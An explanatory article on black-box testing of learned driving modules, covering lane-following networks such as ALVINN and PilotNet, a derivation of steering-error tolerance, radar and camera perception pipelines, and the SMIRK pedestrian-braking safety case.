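# Testing Learned Driving Modules as Black Boxes, from Radar and Camera Perception to End-to-End Lane Following

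## What it means to treat a driving module as a black box

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Much of the software in such systems now consists of neural networks, which engineers train on recorded data instead of programming rule by rule. These networks are hard to check by the usual means because reading their code reveals very little about what the car will do. Testers therefore often use black-box testing, in which they feed in sensor data and judge the software by its recorded outputs, without examining how it works internally.

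*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout of a driving stack, the chain of software that turns sensor readings into driving commands. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect the raw readings. Perception software uses them to work out which objects surround the car, where they are, and where the car itself is. Planning software chooses a path through that scene, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In this kind of stack, called a modular pipeline, the parts meet at interfaces that people designed, such as a list of objects with a position and speed for each. A tester can therefore stop the chain at an interface and inspect the data there.

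End-to-end driving removes most or all of those interfaces. One trained network, or one stack of jointly trained parts, takes in sensor data and outputs a steering command or a planned path. Most of these networks learn by imitation, from recordings of expert drivers. A simple example is a lane-following network, which takes an image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) separates a "tactical function", which covers perceiving the surroundings and planning manoeuvres, from an "operational function", which covers the small corrections that hold a lane position. A lane-following network does some of both in a single pass, so the tester has no object list or path to inspect in between.

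Some systems combine the two designs. At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA presented an architecture in which a conventional stack and a learned one each generate a trajectory and an arbitration layer selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). Research on testing still leans towards the older, modular design. Among studies of complete driving systems, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists 29 with modular architectures, eight with end-to-end ones and one whose makers did not disclose the architecture. In testing, a module can be any one learned part of a driving system, or the whole system if a single network does everything.

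### The task and the component

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, put the abstraction in mathematical form by separating a task from the component that performs it. A task is a function T: X → Y. X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs, and T(x) is the correct output for the input x. A component is another function C: X → Y, which engineers build to approximate T. An error, or "misperception", is a case where C(x) ≠ T(x). The same form fits quite different modules:

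- Radar tracking: from a sequence of radar returns to a list of tracked objects with positions and speeds.
- Object detection: from a camera image to a set of bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark each car, pedestrian or cyclist.
- Lane following: from a front-camera image to a steering angle.

A tracker has memory, so its output depends on earlier frames as well as the current one. In the case study by Salay and colleagues, the tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, which is almost a second of driving at ten frames a second. Such a module still counts as a function if its input x includes the history.

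The inequality also needs a tolerance, because nobody would act on a bounding box that is two centimetres off or a steering angle a tenth of a degree from the reference. Salay and colleagues accept a box that matches the true one well enough, and they count only errors that could contribute to a crash. One of their examples is failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres, whereas missing one much farther away may be harmless. The tester therefore has to decide which errors matter, which requires knowing about the car's speed, its brakes and the traffic around it, none of which appears in the definition of C.

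### Why nobody can write the task down

For a sorting routine, T is easy to state: the output holds the same items in order. Perception has no comparable specification. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of requiring a car to detect and avoid every pedestrian in every image that contains one. Stating this formally would mean describing the set of all images that contain pedestrians. Nobody can describe exactly what a pedestrian looks like, let alone in every kind of weather, light and camera angle. Nor can anyone specify which grids of pixel values make sense as images, though only a few do.

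They also argue that an error-free way to read the number and positions of pedestrians off an image would already do the job engineers trained the network for. The manufacturer could put that procedure in the car. Salay and colleagues give the same difficulty of specifying perception as the reason developers prefer machine learning for it. Even a more diligent supplier therefore could not provide the missing specification.

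Researchers can prove that some neural networks meet safety requirements. Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose inputs are quantities such as the position of an intruding aircraft. Because each input has a known meaning, engineers can write safety requirements as inequalities, and researchers have proved several of them for a neural-network version of the system.

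For cameras and radar, testers work with substitutes for T. The most common is a labelled sample, a finite set of inputs to which people have attached the right answers. Salay and colleagues ran PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes with a car ahead, and it missed that car in 5.2% of them. They note that readers can follow the study without knowing the detector's internals. We can extend the miss rate to other frames only as far as the sample represents them.

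With a simulator, the tester knows the right answer because they choose the scene before the image is made. They choose a configuration s, which fixes the road, the weather and the position of every pedestrian, and the simulator g renders it as an image g(s). A requirement Φ can then refer to s directly, so that Φ(s, f(g(s))) must hold for every s, where f is the module. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose proving such statements instead of testing a sample of configurations. Either way, the requirement covers only pedestrians as the simulator draws them.

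A tester can also drop T and state a requirement on the car's behaviour instead. This suits lane following rather well. A car that has drifted a little to the left can return gently or briskly, so a given image has no single correct steering angle, but the tester can still require that the car stay in its lane. Such a requirement covers the vehicle, the road and other road users as well as the module, so the tester has to run all of them together.

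### How much the tester can see

Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing differ in how much of the module the tester can access. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. Grey-box testing also uses some internal signals, such as the activity of an intermediate layer of a network. White-box testing uses the full architecture and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define the term differently. They call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A robotaxi company's planner may be a black box to a regulator because the company keeps it secret. A large steering network can be a black box even to the people who trained it and have all its weights. Researchers have proved properties of small networks by analysing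 their weights, but Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques.

Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. A contract, a licence condition or a court order can end secrecy, but the disclosed network is still as complex as before, and only better methods of analysis might make it understandable. A developer who has the weights and tests only inputs and outputs does so by choice. Even when nobody can explain the network as a whole, that developer can run analyses that an outsider cannot, such as calculating how the steering angle responds to each pixel.

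In *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* (2020), Utesch, Brandies and colleagues compared testing autonomous cars with the human driving test, which also treats the driver as a black box, since the examiner watches the candidate drive and never inspects the brain. They note that a neural network's code describes how the system learns, not how it will react. But they doubt that the human test would work unchanged. A candidate has 16 to 21 years of experience of moving about in the world and can generalise from a few situations, so an examiner who sees one roundabout handled well can reasonably assume that the candidate will manage the next. With a network, that assumption needs testing, because two scenes that look identical to a person may be very different as sensor data.

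### Recorded inputs, live driving and the conditions of use

In an open-loop test, the inputs are fixed in advance, so the module's output does not affect the next image. The tester takes recorded images x₁ to x_N, computes C(x) for each, and compares the results with reference answers. Many authors call this offline testing.

In a closed-loop test, or online test, the module drives the vehicle, so its outputs affect its later inputs. At time t, the sensors deliver an input xₜ and the module returns yₜ = C(xₜ). The vehicle moves accordingly, and its new position helps determine xₜ₊₁. Salay and colleagues add the subscript C to the probability of meeting a given frame because a different component could take the car into different situations.

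The terms "offline" and "online" can be misleading here because a system can run live in real traffic while the loop stays open. Utesch and colleagues describe "shadowing", in which a driving system runs in a car on public roads without controlling it, while engineers compare its decisions with those of the human driver. The loop is open because the human's steering determines what the camera sees next. In their "supervised driving", the system drives the car with a human ready to step in, so the loop is closed.

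Every test result also depends on some range of conditions. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016, mentions environment, geography, time of day and road features. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system designed only for access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a draft global United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation had support from major car markets, including China,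 the European Union, Japan and the United States.

These descriptions list conditions in the world, while a module receives pixels or radar returns. Nobody can turn "good lane markings" into an exact set of images, just as nobody can for pedestrians. A system that must stay inside its domain therefore has to recognise the domain's edges through its own sensors or rely on maps and other outside information. Construction zones make this harder because they appear on roads that were inside the domain the day before. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then halted freeway rides in all its markets and described the restriction as temporary (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars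 from US freeways after California ban*). A regulator's ban narrows where a system may drive without altering the conditions its designers built it for, but it does change which test conditions matter for the cars still on the road.

### Why testers choose the abstraction

Corso and colleagues point out that black-box methods apply to a much broader class of systems than white-box methods do, because they need no description of the system's internals. They also consider black-box validation often the only feasible option for large systems. The same lane-following test can run on a large network, a small one, or a hand-written program that looks for painted lines, and the results can be compared. Black-box testing also lets a carmaker test a supplier's detector, or an authority test a carmaker's whole stack, without anyone handing over proprietary code.

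The drawback is that sampling is rarely conclusive. Each run without a failure adds some confidence, but proving that there are no failures might take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs.

Retraining is another reason to treat a driving module as a black box. Developers retrain perception networks often, whenever they find useful new examples or road conditions shift. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so an analysis of the old weights may no longer apply. The task stays the same. In the scheme of Salay and colleagues, T determines the structure of the safety argument, and the labelled test sets do not depend on C, so both carry over to the new version. The measured error rates do not carry over, so someone has to rerun the tests and recompute every bound based on them.

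That leaves a lot of work, and practitioners would like to reuse more. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker. Five of them rated twelve open questions for importance and urgency on a five-point scale. The question of how to build safety evidence that can be reused across rapid retraining and over-the-air updates scored 3.8. Two questions tied for first place at 4.4: how the choice between modular and end-to-end architecture affects testing, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Five raters at one company can't represent the industry, but the ranking suggests that a team can be able to run a test on any architecture and still not know which tests to run.

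### How testers of end-to-end systems work

The best available figures on actual practice come from a December 2025 survey by Liao and colleagues. They wrote a 107-question questionnaire after discussions with four professionals, piloted it with ten people from their own networks, and sent 5,200 emails, mostly to addresses collected from GitHub projects. They received 206 responses, kept the 90 they judged complete and of high quality, and added the ten pilot answers. Of these 100 respondents, 59% worked at research institutes.

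Only 20% of the respondents worked on end-to-end systems. Of these, 65% reported black-box testing, 50% reported grey-box testing and none reported white-box testing. Respondents could choose several answers, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Among respondents who worked on modular systems, 60% reported black-box testing for single modules and 90% for complete systems.

The end-to-end percentages come from about 20 people, three quarters of them at research institutes, so 65% means 13 respondents, and one more or fewer would change the figure by five points. The finding that none of them used white-box methods is also uncertain. If 14% of all such testers used these methods, a random sample of 20 would still include none of them about one time in twenty, and this sample was not random.

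Liao and colleagues explain the zero for white-box testing by saying that the inner workings of end-to-end systems are not directly accessible. This cannot be literally true for a researcher who trains the network on their own machine. Complexity seems the likelier obstacle, and they also say that applying white-box techniques to neural networks remains an open challenge. They suggest that the grey-box half may include people who record signals at intermediate layers and people who use SHAP, a method that scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. Some versions of SHAP need only inputs and outputs, so a stricter questionnaire would have counted people who use those versions as black-box testers.

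The research literature includes white-box tests of end-to-end driving. UniAda, one of the 16 testing methods that Song and colleagues presented to practitioners, uses a network's gradients to compute a single pattern of pixel changes that disturbs both steering and acceleration across many video frames. The practitioners doubted that a real camera would ever record such a pattern.

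## Lane following as a function from camera image to steering angle

Lane-following networks are the simplest end-to-end driving modules, and engineers have built them since the late 1980s.

### ALVINN and DAVE

The first well-known example was ALVINN, which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 inputs. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels supplies 960, a laser range finder supplies 256, and the last input records whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. A layer of 29 units connects these inputs to 45 steering outputs, each standing for one curvature between a sharp left and a sharp right turn. The van follows the curvature whose output is strongest.

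Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images, because real ones would have been hard to collect in enough variety. The target for each image was the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new simulated images, ALVINN came within two output units of the target about 90% of the time, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, then cut training to under five minutes by using a human driver's steering as the target. He had already warned that training on accurate human driving would not teach a network how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

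In 2003, the US defence research agency DARPA began funding DAVE, a project that applied the idea to a radio-controlled car with two cameras. The car crashed about every 20 metres in cluttered surroundings. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) recounts how two of DAVE's developers joined NVIDIA in 2015 to build a version for public roads. That version became PilotNet.

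### PilotNet step by step

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) set out the original design. The input is a colour image 200 pixels wide and 66 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 39,600 numbers in total. A fixed first layer rescales them. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) still used this image format a decade later for a network of the same type.

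Five convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so it can detect the same pattern, such as a painted edge, wherever it appears. In PilotNet, the first three layers move 5 by 5 grids two pixels at a time, and the last two move 3 by 3 grids one pixel at a time. Without padding at the borders, the image shrinks from 66 by 200 to 31 by 98, then 14 by 47, 5 by 22, 3 by 20 and finally 1 by 18. Each position in the final output holds a set of learned features instead of a colour.

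Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, reduce these features to a single steering command. The whole network has about 250,000 adjustable weights. Bojarski and colleagues intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the later layers to act as a controller, but they note that the two roles cannot be cleanly separated in a network trained end to end.

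The network learns to imitate human drivers. By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of people driving, with the video matched to the steering command at each moment. They sampled ten frames per second, using only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and included extra frames from bends because most driving is nearly straight. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ is an image, f(xᵢ) is the network's command and yᵢ is the human's.

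This alone would produce a car that slowly drifts off the road, for the reason Pomerleau gave. NVIDIA therefore mounted one camera to the left of the central one and another to the right. The left camera records roughly what the central camera would record if the car had strayed to the left, so the team paired its image with a command that would steer the car back to its proper position and direction within two seconds. They made further shifts and rotations by distorting the images, assuming that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground. In early trials on a small wheeled robot, Bojarski and colleagues found that a network trained only on sideways shifts stayed on a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. It could correct its position but not its heading until they added rotated images to the training data.

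### Scoring by interventions

The 2016 team scored PilotNet by how often a person would have had to take over. Their simulator replays recorded video and shifts each frame to match the position into which the network has steered a virtual car, so it is a closed-loop test. When the car is more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back. The score charges six seconds for each one, the time the team assumed a person would need to take control, recentre the car and restart the system:

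autonomy = (1 − 6n/t) × 100%

Here n is the number of interventions and t is the length of the test in seconds. Ten interventions in a 600-second test count as 60 lost seconds, which gives a score of 90%.

On real roads, Bojarski and colleagues measured the share of time in which the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. They reported about 98% for a typical drive near their New Jersey office, and no interventions in ten miles on a highway. Under the six-second rule, 98% would mean one intervention every five minutes, or 36 over the roughly three hours of recorded routes in the simulator, which is a lot for a score that sounds close to perfect. The group later used the average distance between interventions, which is harder to misread. An early PilotNet managed about 10 km on a New Jersey highway, and the best version in 2020 averaged about 500 km on highways.

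### What the signature leaves out

PilotNet is a function from a camera image to a steering angle, f(image) = angle. A tester can run f on any image of the right size and get an angle, and much lane-following testing starts this way. But several things that help determine where the car goes are not among the function's inputs or outputs.

The correct steering angle depends on the car's speed as well as the camera image. Shortly before a bend, a fast car and a slow one record nearly the same image but need different commands. The fast car has to begin turning earlier, because the steering takes time to act and the car covers more ground in the meantime. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, tested this with one-tenth-scale cars on a 17-metre track. Networks trained on fast laps could not drive slow ones, and vice versa.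 A tester who runs a network slowly for safety may therefore reject one that drives well at the speed of its training data.

A single image also can't show whether the car is drifting towards the line or away from it. Past frames contain that information, and the amount of change between them indicates the speed. But the network may not learn to infer speed from these changes. In an example by Tampuu and colleagues, the training car always drives at 50 km/h on straights and 25 km/h in bends, so the shape of the road already predicts the speed, and the network can do equally well in training without inferring it from past frames.

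At a fork in the road, two different steering angles are correct for the same image. ALVINN sometimes produced two very different directions there, and the van swung between them. The 2016 version of PilotNet avoided the problem because it was trained only on lane keeping. Later networks also take a route command, such as "turn left", as input. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the usual method is to build a separate set of output layers for each command and switch between them.

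The function f also omits steps that happen outside the network. In the 2020 PilotNet, software first removes lens distortion, then redraws the image as if the camera stood at a standard point, 1.47 metres above the rear axle and 1.77 metres in front of it. Finally, it crops out the sky and shrinks the rest. A tester who supplies ready-made crops skips these steps. If the camera is miscalibrated, the lane will appear in the wrong part of the crop, and the car may steer badly even though f has passed every test.

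The function f also doesn't account for the delay between the camera taking an image and the car carrying out the resulting command. In a tenth of a second, the car moves 0.9 metres at 20 miles per hour and 3 metres at 30 metres per second. Training doesn't penalise this delay, because the squared error is the same however long the computation takes. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild compensated for the delay, rather than trying to shorten it, by pairing each training image with the steering command from slightly later. The network then predicts the command that will be right when the computation ends. Their recordings ran at 20 frames per second, so each one-frame shift made up for 50 milliseconds of delay.

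After the delay, the software and hardware of the low-level controller turn the command into a movement of the wheels. The same steering angle can lead to different paths, depending on the car's build and the road's surface and sideways slope.

Finally, describing lane following as a function leaves out randomness. A network like PilotNet always returns the same number for the same image, but many newer driving models do not. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Alpamayo models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path, so two runs on the same scene can give different paths. A tester then has to decide which path to evaluate. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tested one of these models, Alpamayo 1.5, which can produce several paths but gives no score for ranking them. The paper therefore measured error and collisions on the first path, and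 drew 16 paths per frame to see how much they varied. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) compares a model's outputs before and after an edit to the scene, using the same random seed for both runs. This keeps chance out of the comparison, but each comparison covers only one of the paths the model might have produced.

A fuller signature takes two lines:

path = f(recent images, speed, route command, random seed)

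steering at time t + d = controller(path, state of the car)

Here t is the time of the latest image and d is the delay. A tester can still treat f as a black box, but should say which of these inputs varied in the test, which stayed fixed, and whether the box includes the image processing and the controller.

### Angle, curvature or path

"Steering angle" can mean the angle of the steering wheel or the much smaller angle of the front wheels. The original PilotNet instead outputs 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car should follow. The radius itself would be awkward to use because it becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero, from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns.

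Using the curvature 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius, also makes the network's output independent of the car. In the simplest model of steering, 1/r = tan δ / L, where δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. To follow a circle with a radius of 100 metres, a car with a wheelbase of 3.0 metres turns its front wheels by 1.7 degrees and one with a wheelbase of 2.6 metres by 1.5 degrees, but the network can output the same curvature for both.

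By 2020 NVIDIA had replaced the single steering command with a path. Bojarski and colleagues made the change because a steering command does not determine where a real car will go, does not show where the car is heading next, and is hard to combine with a separate obstacle-detection system. The newer training labels consist of 100 three-dimensional points, one metre apart, and an independent controller steers the car along the predicted path. The network outputs seven alternative paths: one for keeping the lane, four for the two halves of a lane change to the left or right, and two for the left and right branches of a fork. An external navigation system picks one.

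A path also helps the tester, who can lay it over a map and see whether it crosses a lane line. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that paths have become the dominant output in research on end-to-end driving, partly for this reason. They also warn that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the network. A controller that smooths out a jittery path makes the car's motion steadier than the path itself, so a closed-loop result measures the network and controller together. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting the controller's details with the results.

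### What current systems take in and put out

Current end-to-end models typically take camera images, navigation commands and the vehicle's own state as input and output a future path (Yang, Wang and colleagues, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes a sequence of images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, plus optional text such as navigation instructions. It first generates a short explanation of its driving decision, then a path of 64 points at ten per second, each with a position and a heading. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output in road tests.

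NVIDIA says the 2026 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, which is more than 100,000 times as many as the original PilotNet. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* model card lists six cameras, with four past frames from each, in its validated configurations. Besides the path, the model can output written reasoning, broad manoeuvres and answers to questions about the scene. A black-box tester therefore has more outputs to examine than with PilotNet, though only the path moves the car.

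Alpamayo-R1 still uses curvature internally. It represents its path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, from which it computes the path's points. ALVINN also output a curvature, which it chose from 45 options.

The running example is the older, simpler kind of network. Because it has a single output, we can calculate by hand how large an error the car can tolerate.

### From steering error to lane departure

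The calculation comes from Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, who needed a steering limit in order to verify small lane-following networks mathematically in the driving simulator CARLA. Their lane is 3.500 metres wide and their car, a Tesla Model 3 with its mirrors, is 2.164 metres wide. When the car is centred, the room on each side is

(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres.

This is the limit on the cross-track error, the distance from the centre of the vehicle to the centre of its lane. PilotNet's simulator counted an intervention only when this error exceeded one metre. With an error of one metre, a car of this width would be 33 centimetres over the line in this lane.

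To find how large a steering error uses up the 0.668 metres, Ghalan and colleagues use the bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. Let v be the car's forward speed, L its wheelbase, and Δδ a constant error in the angle of the front wheels, in radians. Suppose the car is centred and pointing along a straight lane when the error begins.

1. The error turns the car at a rate of about vΔδ/L radians per second. (The exact expression contains tan Δδ, which is almost equal to Δδ for small angles.)
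2. After t seconds the car therefore points vΔδt/L radians away from the direction of the lane.
3. The car's sideways speed is its forward speed times this angle, or v²Δδt/L.
4. Adding up the sideways speed over T seconds gives the lateral offset, y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

The result is the school formula for constant acceleration, ½aT², with a sideways acceleration of a = v²Δδ/L. Setting y equal to 0.668 metres and solving for the steering error gives the tolerance:

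Δδ = 2L × 0.668 / (v²T²)

In the study, v is 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour), L is 3.005 metres and T is 1.85 seconds, so the tolerance is 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, and on that scale the tolerance is 0.0120. For a network that outputs curvature, the formula does not include the wheelbase, and the tolerance is 0.0049 per metre, which is the difference between driving straight and following a bend with a radius of about 205 metres.

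T needs the most care. It is the time a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane, and no property of the car or the road determines it. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T once, on a simulated highway, by finding the steering bias at which their cars began to leave the lane, and then used the same value on a second road. The tolerance is sensitive to T because the formula squares it. Setting T to 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a human driver takes to react to a surprise, raises the tolerance from 0.84 to 1.28 degrees. The study's pass-or-fail verdicts on the highway held across a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. But the tolerance varies almost threefold across that range, so 0.84 degrees is a working figure for these networks in this simulator, not a constant of lane following.

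The figure is also slightly generous. By the time the car has moved 0.668 metres sideways, it points about 4.6 degrees away from the lane direction, so the leading front corner of a car about 4.7 metres long is already nearly 20 centimetres over the line.

The error also has to persist in one direction. The networks in the study issue a new command every 0.2 seconds, so 1.85 seconds covers about nine commands. If only the first is wrong by 0.84 degrees and the rest hold the wheels straight, the car ends up about 0.14 metres off centre instead of 0.668, but it still points slightly the wrong way and keeps drifting until a later command turns it back. Ghalan and colleagues therefore compare the tolerance with the average steering deviation along the road. When they used the single worst frame instead, they rejected networks that drove without trouble. An average error computed on recorded images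 is also insufficient, because it may come from harmless jitter or from a steady pull to one side.

Speed matters even more than these details because, for a fixed T, the tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. If T stayed at 1.85 seconds, doubling the speed from 20 to 40 miles per hour would cut the tolerance from 0.84 to 0.21 degrees, and at 60 miles per hour it would be 0.09 degrees. T may well change with speed, and Ghalan and colleagues fitted it only at 20 miles per hour, so anyone testing a faster car would have to fit it again.

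## Radar and camera pipelines as chains of functions

Unlike a lane-following network, a radar or camera pipeline works in several steps, and the output of each step is the input of the next. If the steps are f₁, f₂ and f₃, a tester can treat f₁ alone as the black box, or f₂ and f₃ together, or all three. The test can find only errors that arise in the steps inside the box.

### From radar returns to tracks

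An automotive radar transmits radio signals and records their echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and its change in frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual processing from digitised echoes to a list of targets. The table shows this chain, with tracking added, and the camera chain below it.

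| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: frequency analysis | Digitised echoes from each antenna channel | A grid of signal strengths by distance, direction and relative speed |
| Radar: thresholding | The grid | Points with a position, relative speed and signal strength |
| Radar: clustering | Points | Objects |
| Radar: tracking | Objects from successive frames | Tracks with distance and relative speed |
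| Camera: detection | Image pixels | Boxes with a class and a confidence |
| Camera: projection | A box, plus the camera's height, angle and focal length | A position on the road |

The thresholding step discards the most information. For each cell of the grid, the software decides whether it holds only noise or noise and a target. *The Impact of 2D Segmentation Backbones on Point Cloud Predictions* (2025) calls this yes-or-no value a detection. Wu and colleagues point out that thresholding removes weak responses before any later network can learn from them. If a pedestrian's echo falls below the threshold, the pedestrian is missing from the points, and a tester who starts from recorded points will never find out.

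The radars in *mmSnap* (2025) track moving targets, so the software first removes echoes from anything stationary, which could include a person waiting at the kerb. The pipeline in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) discards radar points outside the track, then accepts a cluster only if it has a minimum number of points that lie close together and move at similar speeds. To identify points outside the track, the software needs the car's own position as well as the radar data. If that position is a few metres off, the filter could delete another car near the edge of the track even though the radar worked perfectly.

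Results for the later steps also depend on the make of radar. According to Wu and colleagues, antenna layout, threshold settings and proprietary processing change how many points a radar produces and where they appear. A network trained on one sensor may therefore learn that sensor's processing instead of anything general about radar, and a good score on one supplier's radar may not carry over to another's.

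### From pixels to a place on the road

The camera chain is shorter. A detection network takes the image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The chain then drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold chosen by the developers.

A box only marks a region of the image, so another step has to work out where the object stands. *Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (2019) does this for cars with simple geometry. It assumes that the road is flat and that the bottom edge of the box marks the point where the object meets the road. Then

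distance = F × h / d

where F is the focal length in pixels, h is the camera's height above the road and d is the number of pixels between the horizon and the bottom of the box.

A camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road, with an image 752 pixels wide that covers 45 degrees, has a focal length of about 900 pixels. A pedestrian's feet appear 34 pixels below the horizon at 40 metres and 17 pixels below it at 80 metres. If the bottom of the bounding box is one pixel too high, the distance estimate is wrong by about 1.2 metres at 40 metres and about 5 metres at 80 metres. This fits the general rule in *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) that the error grows with the square of the distance, even for a perfectly calibrated camera.

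The camera's angle matters even more. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) states that two degrees of pitch can cause errors of more than 10% at typical following distances. The effect is much larger for the camera above. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking and the software does not correct for it, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears to be 52 metres away. A tester who checks only the detector's bounding boxes may record no error, because the box around the pedestrian can still be perfect.

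### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake with two sensors

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, a small, open research prototype that uses a radar and a camera to brake for pedestrians in a commercial driving simulator. They published a safety case for its learned part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, which hosts the code, warns against using it in a real vehicle. SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

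The system works as follows:

1. The radar reports an object and its relative speed.
2. A short program divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, the program calls for a camera check.
3. YOLOv5, a widely used detection network, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
4. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image is familiar. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images like its training data well, so a large rebuilding error marks an image as unfamiliar, and SMIRK rejects the detection.
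5. A set of hand-written rules removes physically absurd results, such as flying pedestrians.
6. If the combined confidence is high enough, the brake manager applies full braking.

Consider an object 40 metres ahead with a closing speed of 12 metres per second. The time to collision is 40/12, or about 3.3 seconds, which is below the 4-second threshold, so the image goes to the detector. For an object 60 metres ahead at the same closing speed, the time to collision is 5 seconds, and the detector receives no image until the object is closer than 48 metres, just over one second later. An error in the radar's speed measurement can change these results. If the radar reported 10 metres per second instead of 12, the time to collision for the nearer object would be exactly 4 seconds, and the detector would not yet receive the image, however clearly it showed a pedestrian.

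SMIRK uses a two-stage design and brakes only when several checks agree, because its developers considered needless braking worse than missing a pedestrian. They explained in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can't prevent the rear-end collision that sudden, needless braking may cause.

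### Scores for the camera component

For the safety case, Borg and colleagues defined the component as steps 3 to 5 and the logic that combines their results. This excludes the radar, the time-to-collision program and the brakes. The performance requirements apply only to objects that the radar is already tracking with a time to collision under 4 seconds. The table gives the main requirements and the results on test images kept out of training.

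| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as checked | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives, but the component meets it when the autoencoder is added. The detector's false positives are mostly pyramids mistaken for pedestrians and loosely drawn boxes around distant children. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, so a loose box around a real child counts as a false positive.

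The rule on consecutive frames is less clear. As written, it allows the same pedestrian within 80 metres to be missed in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. The full component breaks the rule in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the 3% limit but not the written one. The detector alone meets both.

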